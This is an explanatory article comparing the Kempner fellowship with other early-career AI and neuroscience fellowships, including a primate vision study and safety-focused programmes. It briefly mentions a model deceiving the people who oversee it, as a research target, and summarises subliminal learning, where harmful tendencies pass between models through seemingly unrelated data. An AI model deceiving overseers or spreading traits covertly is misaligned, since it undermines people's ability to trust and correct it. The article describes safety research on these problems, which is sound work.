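| Brain area | Successful searches with textures | Successful searches with objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The object generator worked better in the later areas than in the earlier ones. In PIT, the two generators did about equally well, partly because textures succeeded less often there than in V1 and V4. After the searches, texture pictures produced the stronger response in PIT between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and object pictures did so from about 110 milliseconds.

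The two searches at a single site often produced pictures that looked quite different as a whole but shared a detail. At one PIT site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface and the object search with a bird whose neck had a similar curve, and the site fired about equally for both. Wang and Ponce conclude that many PIT neurons respond to local features that different objects share. The overlap is statistically clear but weak. The median correlation between the image regions linked to firing was 0.13 for two pictures from the same site and close to zero for pictures from different sites.

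The researchers ran the same searches on units in artificial vision networks. Textures produced the stronger responses at every layer, even the last one, which outputs the object's name, so these networks don't reproduce the balance in PIT. It is less clear what that balance reflects, because the two generators differ in architecture and training as well as in the pictures they make, and the study didn't separate the effects of these differences.

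Wang is the first of two authors and gives the Kempner Institute as an affiliation, but part of the project came from outside the fellowship. Before the fellowship, Wang was Carlos Ponce's Ph.D. student and moved with Ponce's lab from Washington University in St. Louis to Harvard Medical School, according to Wang's profile on the website of Cengiz Pehlevan's Harvard research group. Committees at both universities approved the animal work, so some of the recordings probably predate the fellowship.

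### Which of the five needed both AI and neuroscience?

Only Wang and Ponce's study clearly needed both image generators and brain recordings. They needed the generators to avoid choosing pictures by hand, and the recordings to learn about brains as well as artificial networks.

Multitask Preplay connects AI with psychology more than with neuroscience. Its evidence about people comes from their choices and response times, and the team recorded no brain activity. The inspiration came from neuroscience. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire in sequences that match routes an animal takes only later. The Kempner Institute lists the paper under "Neuroscience & NeuroAI". NeuroAI, which uses AI to understand brains or knowledge of brains to improve AI, is a fair label if it includes the study of behaviour.

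The other three papers would fit in an ordinary computer science department. Orgad's paper uses the logic of lesion studies but no data from brains, and Adversarial Concept Search is entirely about language models. Keller's paper is harder to classify. The Kempner Institute traces Keller's research partly to waves of activity that travel across the cortex, and Keller suggests the new networks could help model the visual system. But the paper's proofs rely on the mathematics of symmetry, and its tests use only digits and video clips.

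A different choice of five papers could easily have given a higher count. The research fellow Greta Tuckute and collaborators, in another study on the institute's November 2026 list, used multilingual AI models to predict brain responses in speakers of 21 languages, work that clearly requires both fields. But for a computer scientist like Keller, the freedom to spend a long time alone on one idea may have mattered more than having neuroscientists nearby.

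## How does it compare with other fellowships for early-career AI researchers?

Six other programmes that pay scientists to study AI or the brain soon after a Ph.D. are useful comparisons. They differ from the Kempner fellowship mainly in how freely researchers choose their questions, how long the post lasts and which subjects are eligible.

The closest comparison is the Kempner Institute's own *Postdoctoral AI Researchers*, which advertises posts on team projects, with an October 2026 start. Princeton University's *AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows* offers posts at Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), an initiative on large AI models. Columbia University's Alan Kanzer Postdoctoral Fellowship and the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Fellows programme, which Keller joined after Harvard, mostly suit neuroscientists.

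The remaining two fellowships fund AI safety research, which aims to stop AI from causing serious harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, created the Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs the Anthropic Fellows Program.

The Buterin fellowship is currently closed to applications. The Future of Life Institute says in *Fellowships* that it will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and that it has no timetable for reopening. Applications for the Kempner jobs closed on 8 June. Princeton's terms are from a round for which it began reviewing candidates on 31 December 2025, so they could change in the next one. Anthropic accepts applications all year.

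In the table, "not stated" means the programme's public description gives no figure or rule. The Buterin fellowship's length comes from Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The weekly pay comes from Anthropic's January 2026 job description, and the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists the same rate.

| | Kempner fellowship | Kempner AI researcher | Princeton PLI | Alan Kanzer | Cold Spring Harbor | Buterin (paused) | Anthropic Fellows |
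|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Fellow | Researcher, investigators and team | Not stated | Fellow and mentor; balance not stated | Fellow | Fellow, within a safety definition | Mentors propose; fellow chooses and shapes |
| Role of mentors | Advise | Work closely on shared projects | Not stated | One or more faculty members supervise | None stated | One at the host university commits in writing | Collaborate closely |
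| Length | Up to 3 years | 1 year, renewable up to 3 | 1 year, renewable | Not stated | 3 years, plus 1 or 2 | 3 years, renewed annually | 4 months, sometimes longer |
| Pay | $100,000 a year | $100,000 a year | $100,000 a year | Not stated | Not stated | $80,000 a year in the US, UK and Canada | $3,850 a week in the US |
| Research money | Up to $10,000 a year | Not stated | Yearly support; amount not stated | Not stated | Lab space and technician; amount not stated | $10,000 fund | Expenses; amount not stated |
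| Compute | Fixed share of Kempner cluster | Not stated | Shared cluster of 300 H100 GPUs | Not stated | Not stated | Can use the $10,000 fund | About $15,000 a month |
| Eligibility | Ph.D. between 1 September 2024 and 1 September 2027 | Ph.D. between 15 September 2024 and 15 October 2026 | Ph.D. expected | Early-career scientists; dates not stated | Recent Ph.D. | Host mentor; any country | Python and right to work; no Ph.D. needed |
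| Limits on subject | Intelligence; mainly computational | Three set areas | Large AI models and their uses | Brain | Neuroscience in a recent search, including NeuroAI | AI existential safety | Anthropic's priorities, mostly safety |

### What the fellowship adds to a Kempner job

The institute's AI researchers earn the same salary as its fellows, work in the same place and can stay for the same maximum of three years. The Ph.D. date requirements are also similar. The comparison therefore shows fairly clearly what fellows gain, which is mostly the freedom to choose their research question and a more secure post.

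Applicants for the fellowship write a proposal for future research, while applicants for the AI researcher jobs submit a two-page statement about their past research, tailored to one of three advertised positions. The positions cover AI models for science, models of brain activity, and cell and protein biology. AI researchers help develop questions, but the Kempner Institute says the jobs are less about "fully independent research directions" than some traditional postdoctoral posts.

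They are also less secure. Each reappointment depends on funding, the project's needs, the researcher's performance and whether both sides want to continue. A researcher who started in October 2026 and wanted to be sure of work the next autumn would have to start looking almost immediately. The Kempner Institute's call for fellows lists no such yearly conditions, although "up to 3 years" doesn't quite guarantee three.

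The 2024–25 cluster rules favoured investigators over fellows, so an AI researcher on an investigator's project may be able to run bigger experiments than a fellow can. One of these project jobs could involve building a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, that predicts neural activity across several brain regions. Someone who wants to learn how to do that might sensibly prefer the job to the fellowship.

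Fellowships at Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI) have the same salary and a similar yearly renewal, with no stated maximum. Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities also offered $100,000 for related posts on AI and society (*Applications open for AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows*, 2026). It is unclear how much freedom PLI fellows have. They join a core team of faculty, engineers and students, but they also submit a research statement and get yearly research support, so an applicant should ask before accepting. Princeton lists AI safety as one of PLI's interests, while the Kempner Institute's call for fellows doesn't list it.

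### More independence at Cold Spring Harbor, less at Columbia

Cold Spring Harbor gives its fellows more independence than the Kempner Institute does. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Current CSHL Fellows*, they direct their own research programmes, with laboratory space and a technician, and have no teaching or administrative duties. They may apply for grants but don't have to. In an undated recruiting message, *open faculty and fellow positions at CSHL*, faculty member Engel also mentioned resources for a small research group and a chance of promotion to the faculty. Kempner fellows don't get a technician or a stated route to a Harvard professorship.

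A computer scientist would have little use for some of this independence. A technician can keep a biology laboratory running, but someone who studies language models would probably prefer more GPUs, and Cold Spring Harbor doesn't state how much compute its fellows receive. The fellowship also wouldn't suit every AI topic. The search described in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *CSHL Simons Fellow in NEUROSCIENCE* welcomed expertise in NeuroAI and machine learning, but the successful candidate would join a neuroscience group. Keller, whose work connects image networks with the visual system, was a more natural candidate than most of the Kempner fellows who study language models.

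Mentors have a larger role at Columbia. The Zuckerman Institute's Alan Kanzer Postdoctoral Fellows all have named faculty mentors, and many work in a mentor's lab. Sandra Romero Pinto, for example, plans to work with Dmitriy Aronov on memory in birds that hide food. Aronov's lab had already found a possible neural code for those memories. Romero Pinto's question about how that code relates to the brain's map of places may well be her own, but it builds on the lab's existing research.

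Many Kanzer projects also depend on animal experiments, which could not be a Kempner fellow's main work. The two fellowships probably compete most for people like Sreejan Kumar, a Kanzer fellow who uses recurrent networks to model flexible behaviour. Anyone choosing between them would need to ask Columbia about the Kanzer fellowship's pay and length. The fellowship can end before a fellow's research does. Jessica Zung, a former Kanzer fellow, was still in the same lab in October 2026 with support from two other awards.

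### Two different ideas of safety work

The Buterin fellowship and Anthropic's programme both fund safety research, but they have nearly opposite attitudes to the companies that build advanced AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* limits eligible research to work that helps prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning an event, such as human extinction, that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Interpretability research counts only to the extent that it helps researchers judge whether a model's behaviour in new situations could cause such a catastrophe. Work that makes AI generally more capable doesn't count unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing the risk. Orgad's work on the weights behind harmful answers could probably have qualified with a suitable plan, but Saphra's joint work on predicting a model's mistakes would have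 needed a longer argument.

Buterin fellows must also agree to give half of their gross pay, including any stock options or bonuses, to a charity if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing. The condition covers companies that the Future of Life Institute considers to be racing to build AI at or above human level without pushing for strong, binding regulation, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The institute considers it harmful to join such a company, even to work on its safety team. A fellow with a salary of $300,000 would give $150,000 a year, and the pledge has no stated end date.

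Anthropic, by contrast, counts hiring fellows as a success of its programme. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows then joined the company to work full-time on safety. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship. The January job description gave higher figures, with over 80% producing papers and over 40% receiving job offers. The later figures don't necessarily mean that fellows are doing worse, because the January ones described earlier cohorts and counted different things, such as job offers rather than hires.

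The Anthropic Fellows Program has also expanded beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine learning system performance for the January 2027 start, so applicants interested mainly in safety should choose their track carefully.

Anthropic pays much more per month than the other programmes with published figures. Four months at $3,850 a week comes to about $66,700, which is what a Kempner fellow earns in eight months. The two programmes are closer in compute. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, Anthropic's $15,000 a month keeps about seven running all the time. If 18 Kempner fellows share the 126 GPUs estimated from the 2024–25 rules, each also has about seven, though the chips may differ. The big difference is that a Kempner fellow can use them for three years rather than four months. At the same rental price, the Buterin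 fellowship's entire $10,000 fund would keep seven GPUs running for about 20 days, so a Buterin fellow with expensive experiments would depend on the host university for compute.

### A choice for one new Ph.D.

A hypothetical computer scientist will finish her Ph.D. in spring 2027. She studies the internals of language models and wants to find signs that a model is deceiving the people who oversee it. The Kempner Institute and Anthropic have both offered her a place. The Buterin fellowship might have given her several years to work on this, but she can't apply for it.

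Her topic would fit at Harvard, because the Kempner Institute lists a better scientific understanding of deep learning among the subjects it supports. The main reason to go there is that the fellowship lasts three years. A sign of deception that works in one model may fail in the next, and it could take her a year to discover that she has been measuring something else, such as the model's uncertainty. She would still have time to try another method. She could also study questions that a company might not propose, including whether its own safety methods work.

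But she would be equally free to drift away from safety. University hiring committees will judge her on whether other researchers admire her papers, and that may not depend on whether the papers make AI safer. With so few fellows focused on safety, she might also have to look outside the institute for people who can tell her when a result doesn't matter. A full term that starts in September 2027 ends in 2030, so if she expects dangerous AI models before then, her best work could come too late.

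At Anthropic, she would work closely with safety researchers from the start. They would suggest projects they already consider important, which could save her months of searching. Four months can be enough for a substantial result. Anthropic's fellows studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way, even after careful filtering, but only when both models had the same base model.

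Anthropic's programme would limit her choice of questions, because the mentors propose projects that fit the company's priorities. Short projects also suit questions with quick answers. She might not get to look inside Anthropic's strongest models either. According to Anthropic's job description, fellows mainly use outside resources such as open-source models and public interfaces, and public interfaces rarely expose a model's internals. She could end up studying the same open models she would have used at Harvard. She might also need another job after four months, because Anthropic doesn't promise to hire its fellows.

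The Kempner fellowship seems the better choice for a researcher who already has a question she believes in, because Anthropic's programme is too short for her to get very far with it. Anthropic's mentors could help someone who has never worked on safety avoid spending three years on the wrong problem.

She may be able to do both fellowships. Anthropic started a cohort in May 2026, and if it does so again in May 2027, a four-month place would end around the time the Kempner fellowship begins. Otherwise, she could ask Harvard for unpaid leave in her second year. She would lose about $33,300 in salary and receive about $66,700 from Anthropic at the current rate. The Kempner Institute would have to agree that the time away would enrich her research, and Anthropic's preference for public results should make it easier to continue the work at Harvard.

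This plan would be harder for a foreign researcher. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, who must have or get their own permission to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada. The Kempner Institute won't approve leave if a fellow's visa restricts outside work or if the university would have to change the visa.

### Should a donor pay for broad fellowships or safety-specific ones?

The imagined scientist has her own research question, so a broad fellowship can support as much safety research as she chooses to do. But a donor who wants more safety research can't count on the next fellow making the same choice.

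If future Kempner fellows resemble the first thirty, a donor would have to fund about thirty fellowships to expect one fellow whose main subject is safety. At $100,000 in salary and $10,000 in research money per fellow each year, thirty three-year fellowships would cost $9.9 million before benefits, compute and overheads. The same sum would fund more than 35 fellowships of the same length on the Buterin terms, all of them for safety research.

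That calculation is too favourable to targeted funding. It leaves out the interpretability work of fellows such as Fel and Wang, and it assumes that the donor could find more than 35 strong candidates. The Future of Life Institute lists only four postdoctoral winners, from the classes of 2022 to 2024. The number of applicants isn't public, so it is hard to tell whether the programme lacked money or suitable people.

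A broad programme also lets scientists disagree with the donor about what would make AI safer, which matters because safety funders disagree with one another. For example, Anthropic would count a researcher who left a fellowship to join its safety team as a success, while the Buterin pledge would require her to give half of her pay to charity. A donor who is confident about which kind of safety work helps should probably fund it directly. Donors who are unsure have more reason to fund broad fellowships, though they will get less safety research for their money.
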